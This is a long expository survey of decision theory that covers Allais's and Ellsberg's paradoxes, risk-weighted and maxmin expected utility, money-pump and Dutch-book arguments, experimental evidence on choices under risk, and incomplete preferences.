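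Buchak's theory has a different difficulty with outcomes. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that money is not an end in itself. A million dollars might bring a happy life or a miserable one, so it is a further gamble. An expected utility maximiser can replace the million with a single number, its average utility, but Buchak's agent cannot, because a risk function applies to the chances of final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg modelled each prize as a bell curve of utilities centred on 0, 1 or 2. When the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced Allais's choices.

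Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that the curves should be lopsided, since a million dollars makes a bad life unlikely but not impossible. If they are, and $5 million has only 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, r(p) = p² produces Allais's choices for spreads of up to 0.17. She also argues that people answering the question treat the prizes as good in themselves, just as they accept the stipulated details of any thought experiment. The second answer seems better, but it means the example shows only that a certain way of reasoning about risk makes sense. Someone who was really offered these lotteries might still be wrong to choose L₁ and L₄.

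### Describing how people weigh chances

Buchak's theory belongs to a family of theories that economists developed mainly to describe behaviour. In rank-dependent utility theory, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and its rank from worst to best. The formula is the same as Buchak's, but one can use it without claiming that the weights are reasonable.

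Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, reports that people typically give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, with the change at about one in three. One of the functions he studies is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᵃ), with a between 0 and 1.

If a = 0.65, the drop from 100% to 99% reduces the weight by about 0.049, and the drop from 11% to 10% reduces it by about 0.009. The function r(p) = p² produces the same asymmetry. But Prelec's curve also gives a 1% chance a weight of nearly 7%, whereas squaring gives it a weight of 0.01%. The higher weight would help explain why people buy lottery tickets.

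Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory combines weighted probabilities with outcomes measured as gains and losses from a starting point. The original 1979 version weights each probability separately, so it can favour a gamble that is worse in every respect. Their 1992 version fixed this by using rank-dependent weights.

### Paying to keep a sure million

Critics of Allais's choices have long argued that an agent that makes them will lose money. Some of these arguments fail if the agent looks ahead. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, Jacob values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 with probability 0.3. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. The bet is worth 9 cents to Jacob, and he would want at least 51 cents to sell it if he didn't already own it. If he considers each offer separately, he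 refuses both and misses a guaranteed profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that if he knows about both offers, he will plan to accept both. He needs only foresight to carry out this plan, because once he has bought the bet, he prefers to sell it.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave an argument that is harder to answer. Suppose the draw happens in two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is above 11. If it is, the agent gets a fixed prize; otherwise, the agent chooses between $1 million and S.

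Hammond's first premise is that this choice depends only on what can still happen, so the agent chooses the same way whether the fixed prize was $1 million or nothing. His second is that only consequences matter. Choosing before the first stage offers the same final chances as choosing after it, so the agent should make the same choice at either time. He also assumes that the agent could face any such problem. An agent that would choose S after the first stage must therefore choose L₂ and L₄, and one that would choose the million must choose L₁ and L₃, so neither can show Allais's pattern.

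Rejecting the second premise would let the agent choose differently before and after the draw, but Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such an agent can be made to pay. His Independence Money Pump works on Buchak's agent with the numbers above. That agent values S at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it prefers S to $1 million, although it prefers L₁ to L₂.

Suppose the agent holds $1 million. A dealer offers to leave it alone for a small fee and explains that if it refuses, he will draw a numbered ticket. If the number is above 11, the agent will keep its million and the dealer will leave. If the number is 11 or lower, he will offer to swap the million for S.

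The agent could keep its million by refusing both offers. But it foresees that it would swap after a low ticket, because S is worth 1.65 to it and the million is worth only 1. Refusing to pay the fee therefore means choosing L₂, which is worth 0.9901. If the fee lowers the utility of the million only to 0.995, the agent pays it. Whichever ticket the dealer would have drawn, the agent ends up with less than if it had refused both offers.

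The assumptions are those of the Upfront Money Pump, including backward induction and decision-tree separability. The argument needs neither completeness nor transitivity.

The same problem arises without a dealer. Suppose the agent may choose between L₁ and L₂ now, or first learn for free whether its ticket is above 11. If it waited and learned that the number was low, it would choose S, so waiting also amounts to choosing L₂. It therefore prefers to choose without the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal of free information among the main objections to theories that reject independence.

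### Which version of independence each argument reaches

An agent with Allais's choices need not prefer S to the million. If it prefers the million to S, a similar scheme starting from L₄ makes it pay. But if it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap, neither scheme works. Gustafsson points out that Allais's two choices alone do not violate the common one-way version of independence, under which a strict preference between two lotteries remains when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

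The dealer has another money pump for this case. The agent holds a ticket that yields L₃ if a fair coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to replace L₃ with L₄, or L₂ with L₁, for $2. The agent would accept either swap if its preferences are strong enough. Before the toss, the dealer offers to leave without proposing a swap if the agent pays him $1.

Without any swaps, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. With the swaps, it has the same chances of the same amounts, each less $2. So it pays $1 to avoid paying $2, though it could have kept the original chances for free. The argument assumes that the agent prefers one gamble to another if the second has the same chances of the same outcomes, each made slightly worse. This is a very weak dominance principle, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts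 a stronger one.

This pump shows only that changing the shared part of two gambles cannot reverse a strict preference between them. The pump with the sure million shows the same for mixing both gambles with a third. Neither result is strong enough for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because both allow an agent to prefer X to Y but be indifferent once each is mixed with Z. Gustafsson deals with this agent by attaching a charge to X, small enough that the agent still prefers X to Y. The charge makes the mixture containing X slightly worse than the mixture containing Y, so the preference reverses and the pump applies again.

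| Argument | What it rules out | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with the coin toss | A strict preference that reverses when the shared part changes | Weak dominance |
| Pump with the sure million | A strict preference that reverses when both options are mixed with a third | None |
| The same pump, with a charge on X | A strict preference that disappears in the mixture | Completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |
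| The same pump, extended to ties | Any violation of two-way independence | The same three, and that any charge makes an option worse |
| Hammond's argument | Any violation of two-way independence | The agent chooses the same way before and after the draw |

Hammond reaches the two-way version directly because his premises apply to everything the agent would be willing to choose, including ties. But he has to equate preferences with what the agent would choose, so an agent that must choose something can't have preferential gaps.

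### Keeping to the plan

In the pump with the sure million, the agent pays only because it expects to accept S after a low ticket. If it were sure it would refuse S, it would keep the million without paying.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the agent may refuse. For an agent that violates independence, the value of what it gets on one ticket depends on what it would get on the others, and Machina saw no reason for that to change once the dealer has drawn a ticket. The risk the agent has borne can still matter after it has passed. On this view, the agent should still compare L₁ with L₂ as wholes, and that comparison favours keeping the million.

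The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts the plan it considers best at the start and keeps to it, even when it would choose differently without the plan. He argues on practical grounds that a resolute agent does better than one that has the same preferences between gambles but only looks ahead, because the resolute agent keeps its million without paying a fee.

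Gustafsson replies by asking what happens in a resolute agent after it draws a low ticket. It may still prefer S but keep the million because that was the plan. Then it acts against its own preference, and nothing else can justify this, since its outcomes already include everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier answers that adopting and following the plan leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. Gustafsson responds that this was a good reason at the start, but that after the draw the alternative to following the plan is S, which the agent prefers. A more cautious policy of following plans only when one doesn't prefer to abandon them wouldn't help, because the agent does prefer to abandon this one.

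Or perhaps making the plan changes the agent, so that it can no longer accept S or no longer wants S. Gustafsson doubts that plans remove abilities, since people can break the plans they make. Either change would also be a further option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original problem doesn't include it. If we add that option, we can make it so costly that the agent would rather pay the dealer. And if an agent must replace its preferences to avoid paying, that counts against the preferences it had.

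The remaining possibility is that the agent cares about keeping its plans, or about not being exploited. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson answers that anything the agent cares about belongs in the outcomes. The choice after a low ticket is then between "the million, having kept my plan" and "S, having broken it", and the agent may prefer the first. Gustafsson puts part of Machina's proposal in this category too. He grants that an agent with such preferences can escape the pump, but considers the preferences irrational, because having once decided something is no reason to do it, and by the time of the second offer, whatever the agent could have had by choosing differently is a sunk cost.

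This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion when used against Machina. Independence makes the prize on tickets 12–100 irrelevant to the choice between the million and S before the draw, and separability makes it irrelevant afterwards. Machina rejects both for the same reason, so calling the undrawn tickets a sunk cost only restates the disagreement. The argument doesn't beg the question against someone who rejects independence but agrees that only outcomes that are still possible matter. Such an agent does pay the fee or refuse free information, and has to explain why that is sensible.

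The resolute agent is a harder case. Gustafsson claims that it acts against its preference, but this assumes that its preference after the draw matches how it would rank S and the million if it were starting afresh. Buchak's formula ranks whole gambles and does not settle whether an agent halfway through a plan should apply it to the whole plan or to what is left. Still, resoluteness has the odd result that two agents with the same tastes, each holding $1 million and facing the same final offer of S, could choose differently because of a prize that neither can now win.

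In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) questions the standard by which paying the dealer counts as a mistake. Most decision theorists judge choices by the agent's own preferences between gambles, and she argues that the dynamic argument for separability fails by that standard. She would judge choices by the more basic desires behind those preferences. In her view, rationality then requires separability only of agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations, so an agent without that desire can rationally make Allais's choices.

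Together, the dynamic arguments imply that an agent that makes Allais's choices must either sometimes pay to restrict its own later choices or let prizes it can no longer win affect what it does. Someone who already thinks of a gamble as a whole may find the second option acceptable, and Gustafsson has not shown that it is incoherent.

### Whether people stand by their choices

Kahneman and Tversky tested a version of the problem with smaller, hypothetical stakes in 1979. The first choice was between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Collins recounts in *Anomalies in expected utility theory* that 82% of participants chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky removed the shared 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

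Such majorities don't show why people choose as they do. Joyce suggests that the sure million makes people feel already rich, so they see "nothing" in L₂ as a loss and overreact to it. Buchak accepts that some people reason this way, and cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that replaced the money with health outcomes. Fourteen of Oliver's 38 participants showed Allais's pattern, and seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons that fit rank-dependent weighting, two gave reasons that fit a shifting sense of loss, and three mixed the two. Seven people are too few to say which kind of reasoning is more common, but both seem to occur.

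Other experimenters tested whether people would change their minds after hearing the case for independence. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, participants made the choices and then picked the more logical of two prepared answers, one defending Allais's choices and the other giving Savage's reasoning. In his first experiment, 40% made Allais's choices but 80% preferred the argument for them. In his second, which described the options more qualitatively, about 40% again made Allais's choices and 50% preferred the argument for them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave participants written arguments for both sides and let them choose again. Most of those who had made Allais's choices kept them. Buchak takes this as evidence that people regard their attitude to risk as reasonable, since they give up intransitive choices more readily when someone points them out.

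In the experiment from the last section, Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the axioms. Their six rules included independence and a rule that changing the shared part of two gambles must not change the choice. Participants could adopt a rule, which would then make some of their choices for them, so adopting one they disagreed with could cost them money. They adopted the rules about 85% of the time. To check that participants were not just agreeing with whatever they read, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Participants adopted these opposite rules about 10% of the time.

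Participants who had adopted a rule violated it about as often as those who had not. Given the chance to revise, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that violated it.

These figures pool all six rules, so they don't show how often people saw a violation of independence as a mistake. The large group that left the conflict unresolved also fits neither side's view well, because those participants neither corrected an error nor rejected the axiom. In a shorter online experiment on independence alone, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to satisfy the axiom. We would expect the opposite if violations were simply errors that careful thought removes.

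How experimenters explain an axiom may also affect people's answers. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke the axioms into steps simple enough to be self-evident before asking people to reconsider their choices. That is a fair way to find out whether people have overlooked something. But a defender of Allais's choices would object if one of the steps were that only possibilities that are still open matter, since Machina denies this.

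Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the Allais effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It can reverse when the risky lotteries divide their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) raises a problem about random error. The paper studies the simpler violation from the first section, in which scaling down both chances of winning reverses the choice. Scaling down also brings the two options closer together in expected utility, so people may choose less reliably. Suppose someone always prefers the safer option but, because of random error, picks it 80% of the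 time in the original pair and only 55% of the time in the scaled-down pair. That person will switch from safe to risky in 36% of attempts and from risky to safe in only 11%. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a violation of independence.

To avoid the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people online to value gambles in related pairs, instead of relying on choices alone. They found no systematic preference that would violate independence. When the same people made ordinary choices, errors could produce the familiar pattern.

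This weakens much of the older evidence, but it does not explain Kahneman and Tversky's result. Such errors pull choices towards an even split, whereas 83% of their participants chose the riskier option in the second pair. The wording and layout of the problem may matter more in their study. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect more likely when experimenters list each lottery's overall probabilities than when they present the lottery in stages, which makes the shared chance easy to see, much as Savage's tickets did.

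## Ellsberg's urn: preferring known odds

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent chooses one bet from each of two pairs.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| First pair: black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Second pair: red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
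| Second pair: black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. These are the two bets with known odds, one in three and two in three.

No probability for black fits both choices. Anyone who prefers red to black, and would rather have $100 than nothing, must think black less likely than red, so its probability is below ⅓. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires

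P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

so the probability of black is above ⅓. In Allais's problem the probabilities were given and no utilities fitted the choices. Here there are only two prizes, so the shape of the utility function makes no difference. Buchak's rule doesn't help either. Her risk function never falls as the chance of winning rises, so between two bets with the same prizes it can never favour the less likely one.

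The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which his theorem uses to derive probabilities from preferences. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. The principle therefore requires an agent that prefers red to black to also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". But adding yellow to black turns unknown odds into known ones, and adding it to red makes known odds unknown.

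In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that this is not a mistake, and that in such situations "many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates. He had asked leading economists and statisticians his questions and let them reconsider their answers. Some obeyed the postulates, some violated them and felt guilty, and others kept their choices knowing about the conflict. Savage had withdrawn his own answer to Allais, but when Ellsberg last asked him, he was among those who knowingly kept choices that violated the postulates. A minority preferred the unknown odds both times, which violates the same principle, and Ellsberg thought their choices no less reasonable.

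### Judging a bet by its worst case

An agent that can't say how likely black is can still say that the probability lies between 0 and ⅔. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, built a theory on this idea, which they published in 1989. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions over the states. It works out an act's expected utility under each one and judges the act by the lowest:

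V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × EU(f(s)).

If C contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. For the urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of ⅓, let b be the probability of black, and measure utility in dollars.

| Bet | Expected value | Worst case | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | the same for every b | $33.3 |
| Black | 100b | no black balls | $0 |
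| Red or yellow | 100(1 − b) | no yellow balls | $33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | the same for every b | $66.7 |

The maxmin agent makes the usual choices. The worst case changes from bet to bet, so no single guess about the urn's contents produces all four values.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's acts and keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity. They replace independence with certainty-independence, which covers only mixtures with a constant act, one that yields the same gamble in every state. For all acts f and g, every constant act h and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

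f ≽ g if and only if pf + (1−p)h ≽ pg + (1−p)h.

They weaken the condition to allow for hedging. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing to the agent. If a fair coin decides which bet the agent holds, each of the 60 balls that aren't red has an even chance of winning $100. The overall chance of winning is then one in three however many of those balls are black, so the mixture is worth $33.3. Full independence would make the mixture as good as either bet. Mixing with a constant act can't provide a hedge, because a constant act does equally well in every state.

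A further condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if f ∼ g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f, so hedging between them never hurts. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences meet these conditions if and only if the maxmin rule represents them for some u and some closed, convex C. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, C is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point.

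The proof begins with constant acts, for which certainty-independence is ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives u. Every act is as good as some constant act, and the constant act's utility is taken as the original act's value. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same utility in every state adds that amount to the value, and that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. Uncertainty aversion implies that an equal mixture of two acts has at least the average of their values. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of weighted averages of the utilities across states, just as a curve that bends downward is the lower edge of its tangent lines. The weights in each average form one distribution in C.

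The statistician Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg. One option gives the agent the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The other gives the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. The usual chooser prefers the first option's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, yet both options give an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn. A maxmin agent can answer that the two bets in the second option hedge each other, since a shortage of black balls lowers the chance of winning one and raises the chance of winning the other. That seems right before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds only the bet on black, with nothing to hedge it.

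Using the full range from 0 to ⅔ makes the agent very cautious, but the theorem doesn't require C to include everything the urn allows. Ellsberg's own rule valued a bet by taking a weighted average of the bet's expected value under the agent's best estimate and the bet's worst expected value. If the estimate is ⅓ for each colour and the two values have equal weight, black is worth $16.7 and "red or yellow" is worth $50, so the agent still makes the usual choices. The maxmin rule gives the same values if b ranges only from ⅙ to ½. A narrow set may therefore mean that the agent knows more or that it is less cautious, and we can't tell which from its choices between these bets.

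Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of artificial agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses the same worst-case rule. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the whole environment correctly, which is implausible when the environment is more complex than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

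### What people will pay for known odds

In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 141 Stanford students about two bags of 100 poker chips. One held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held red and black in an unknown proportion. The students imagined guessing a colour, drawing a chip and winning $100 if they were right. Those who priced both bags would pay $24.34 on average for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. Other students priced only one of the bags, and they offered about the same for either, averaging $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

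The money was hypothetical, but the second result is hard to explain with the maxmin rule, which values each bet regardless of what other bets are available. It suggests that people dislike unknown odds themselves less than they dislike feeling that they could be better informed.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, started from an urn with ten red balls and twenty that are black or white, and looked for the chance of red at which people became indifferent between the bets. Someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely should be indifferent in both pairs when a third of the balls are red. A maxmin agent that considers every proportion possible would bet on red rather than black even if only one ball were red. In the second pair, it would favour the known odds until half the balls were red. Treating the colours as equally likely predicted people's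 choices better than the rival rules did, and aversion to unknown odds had only a secondary effect. The usual choices are common, but few people seem as cautious as an agent that considers every proportion possible.

### The Dutch book theorem

Ramsey and de Finetti's argument from guaranteed losses may seem to rule out the maxmin agent. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and an agent values each at 60 cents. A bookmaker can sell the agent both for $1.20, and the agent will collect exactly $1 whatever the weather. If the agent valued each at 40 cents, the bookmaker could buy both from it for 80 cents and collect the $1. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if its two prices add up to $1.

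The theorem extends this to any set of events. Let p(A) be the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a $1 ticket on A. If the prices break the rules of probability, some finite collection of trades guarantees the agent a loss. For instance, suppose tickets on red and black cost 30 cents each and a ticket on "red or black" costs 50 cents. The bookmaker sells the agent the two single tickets for 60 cents and buys the combined one from it for 50 cents. The payouts cancel whichever ball comes out, so the agent loses 10 cents.

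The converse also holds. If the prices are probabilities, every trade has an expected gain of zero under those probabilities, and so does every finite collection of trades. A collection that lost money for certain would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

The theorem constrains an agent's betting prices, but it assumes rather than proves that the agent has a single price for each ticket, at which it will take either side of the bet. The maxmin agent would pay nothing for a $1 ticket on black, because there may be no black balls, but would want at least 67 cents to sell one, because 60 of the 90 balls may be black. At prices in between, it neither buys nor sells. Each trade it accepts has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in C. The same is true of any collection of these trades, so no bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss.

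It also assumes that a ticket's price doesn't depend on the tickets the agent already holds. The maxmin agent violates this as well. A yellow ticket by itself is worth nothing to the agent, but it would pay up to 67 cents for one if it already held a black ticket, because the pair has known odds of winning.

### Turning down a sure $5

Declining bets can also cost an agent money. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes an agent that cares only about money and knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession, with no new evidence about H in between.

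- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. An agent may reasonably take only one if it is confident enough about H. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent rejects both bets, because rejecting both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true.

An agent with a sharp probability satisfies this automatically. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always attractive. If instead the agent's probability ranges from 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth −$5 at the top of the range and Bet B is worth −$7.50 at the bottom. An agent who applies the maxmin rule to each bet separately rejects both and gives up a guaranteed $5.

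Elga includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit this. But the rule permits it only if the agent ignores the bets it already holds. Suppose it has accepted Bet A. Adding Bet B would replace a position worth −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so it would accept Bet B. If it foresees this, it compares a sure $5 from accepting Bet A with zero from refusing, because after refusing Bet A it would also refuse Bet B. It therefore takes both bets. With a different range of probabilities it might take only Bet B, but it never rejects both if it looks ahead and counts its total winnings. It needs no resolve to keep to its plan, because it still wants Bet B when the offer comes.

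The argument is stronger against an agent that considers accepting each bet neither better nor worse than refusing it, so that either choice is permitted. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that such an agent may refuse both bets, since it need not use the same probability distribution for both choices. Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent without sharp probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

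Elga also considers betting as though one's probability were the midpoint of its range, here 45%, a rule that would always deliver his verdict on the two bets. He objects that this defeats the purpose of a range. If the evidence is too thin to support exactly 45%, it is also too thin to make a $100 ticket on H worth exactly $45. Worse, the rule can guarantee a loss. For an urn with three colours in completely unknown proportions, each colour's probability ranges from 0 to 1, so each midpoint is ½. An agent that used these midpoints as prices would pay $1.50 for three tickets, one on each colour, that together return $1.

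### When free information is unwelcome

The maxmin agent has more trouble when it learns something partway through a decision. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) turns the three-colour problem into a two-stage choice. With the 90-ball urn, someone draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a fixed prize; otherwise, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black.

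When the prize for yellow is $100, the agent plans to bet on black, since that plan amounts to a bet on "black or yellow" and is worth $66.7. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black becomes b/(b + ⅓), which ranges from 0 to ⅔, and the probability of red ranges from ⅓ to 1. A bet on red is now worth $33.3 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red instead.

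An agent that foresees this knows that listening to the announcement amounts to holding "red or yellow", which it values at $33.3. If it can commit to a bet before the announcement, it will do so, and it would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing free information. An expected utility maximiser never would. For announcements s and choices a,

Σ P(s) × max over a of EU(a | s) ≥ max over a of Σ P(s) × EU(a | s).

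The left side is the value of choosing after the announcement, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could make the same choice after every announcement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard such consequences as a reason to stop treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They also object to the choices of an agent that keeps to its plans. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent first pays a fee to add a $100 prize. Its best plan is to bet on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't. After the announcement that the ball isn't yellow, the fee can't be recovered and the yellow prize can't be won, yet the agent's choice still depends on whether it paid. Resolute choice would justify this, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein count it as the mistake of letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

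The agent could also choose how to update so that it still wants to follow its plan. If yellow pays $100, it could keep only the distributions that make black at least as likely as red. If yellow pays nothing, it could keep only those that make red at least as likely as black. It would then follow its plan in both cases, but the same announcement would lead to different beliefs about the urn depending on the prize for yellow, which was not drawn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

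Siniscalchi replies to their critique in *Two out of three ain't bad*, arguing that the odd results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown. Information and commitment are each valuable, and accepting the information can mean losing the commitment. In the urn problem, an agent that could hear the announcement and still bind itself to black would have no reason to refuse to hear it. This explains the refusal well, but not why an agent whose tastes haven't changed, and which foresaw every possible announcement, should need protection from its own later choices.

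The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider remove the conflict by restricting C. Each distribution in C combines a probability that the ball is yellow with a probability that it is black if it isn't yellow. Their restriction, called rectangularity, requires C to contain every pairing of a first probability and a second probability that appear in C. The agent can then work backward from the last stage and always reach the plan it preferred at the start. The urn's set isn't rectangular, because more yellow balls mean fewer black ones.

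If we add the missing combinations, both probabilities range independently from 0 to ⅔. The probability of red, which was exactly ⅓, now ranges from ⅓ × ⅓ = ⅑ to 1. The four bets are worth $11.1, $0, $33.3 and $0, so the agent now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" and no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. It keeps to its plans, but only by ignoring the one fact it knew for certain about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are red.

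A defender can answer that the restriction applies only when the agent expects to learn in stages, and Ellsberg's original problem has no announcement. Hill (2020) goes further and argues that the standard treatments misstate the consistency requirement. A plan covers the contingencies that the agent itself envisages, so the requirement should concern those rather than contingencies a theorist has imposed. On this view, an agent that expects the announcement may reasonably value the bets differently from one that doesn't.

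Al-Najjar and Weinstein would rather explain the usual choices as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged them, so caution makes sense. In the laboratory nobody is manipulating the urn, so the same caution is a mistake. In Fox and Tversky's experiment, nobody could have profited by rigging the bag, because the students could pick their own colour. Those who compared the two bags still offered less for the unknown one, which fits the habit explanation. But a general suspicion of unknown odds should also have lowered offers from students who saw only that bag.

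Even if the usual choices are a mistake, the agent still needs a probability to choose by. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. Symmetry suggests a probability of ⅓ for black in Ellsberg's urn, but it doesn't help with Elga's example, in which a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, and the agent has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga's thesis is that the agent must settle on an exact number, but it leaves open whether different numbers would be equally rational.

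## The egg and the album: options an agent does not rank

An agent can have a Fabergé egg or get back its long-lost wedding album, and it prefers neither to the other. It would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone, but it still does not prefer the egg and a dollar to the album.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses this case to illustrate a preferential gap. As with the apple and the orange, slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it, so the agent is not indifferent and its preferences violate completeness.

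No utility function fits these preferences. If "neither preferred" meant "equal utility", the album would have the same utility as the egg and as the egg with the dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, although the agent prefers it with the dollar.

A large improvement to one option can end a gap, and the agent may well prefer the egg with a million dollars to the album. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson requires only that the agent still prefer neither option after some small loss to one of them. Without that requirement, he notes, the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference. An agent that turned all its indifferences into gaps and changed nothing else would be no easier to exploit.

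### Why having to choose does not prove completeness

Suppose the agent must choose between the two and takes the album. It may take the egg tomorrow, so one choice doesn't reveal a preference. Even if it takes each about half the time over many choices, it could be indifferent or have a gap. To tell which, an observer has to add the dollar to the egg and see whether the agent still sometimes takes the album.

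One can still make completeness true by definition, counting one option as at least as good as another whenever the agent would sometimes choose it over the other. The agent then counts as indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with the dollar, but it prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. These preferences violate transitivity, as do those of the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar, so the agent still has no utility function.

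Completeness may also seem too demanding for a finite mind, which can't hold an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can produce any sum on request without storing them all. This answer covers pairs the agent has never considered, but not the egg and the album, which the agent has compared without reaching a ranking.

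### A set of utility functions

A weaker model does fit. It gives the agent several utility functions instead of one, and the agent likes X at least as much as Y only if every function does:

X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in the set U.

If some of an agent's utility functions give higher utility to X and others to Y, the agent has a gap, meaning it does not rank the two options. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, each dollar adds 1 under both, and the agent can also choose a vase.

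| | Egg | Album | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Second function | 40 | 60 | 45 |

With the dollar, the egg still scores above the album on the first function, at 61, and below it on the second, at 41, so the gap remains. Adding $20 instead closes the gap, because the egg then no longer scores below the album on the second function.

A coin toss between the egg and the album scores 50 under both utility functions, so the agent prefers the toss to the vase, which scores 45. Yet it prefers neither the egg nor the album to the vase, because each scores below 45 under one of the functions. The toss does better because, under each function, the low score for one prize is averaged with the high score for the other.

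Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962. He showed that an agent with incomplete preferences that meet independence and a weak form of continuity still has a utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. However, the function may also rank options that the agent does not. For example, the average of the two functions above gives the egg 50, the album 50 and the egg with the dollar 51. It respects all the agent's preferences, but it also ranks the egg with the dollar above the album, although the agent has no preference between them.

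Gustafsson recounts Aumann's example of an agent that prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when tea is likely. In between, there may be a range of probabilities in which it prefers neither, rather than an exact probability at which it switches. In the set model, each utility function places cocoa at a different point between coffee and tea, and the range runs from the lowest of these points to the highest.

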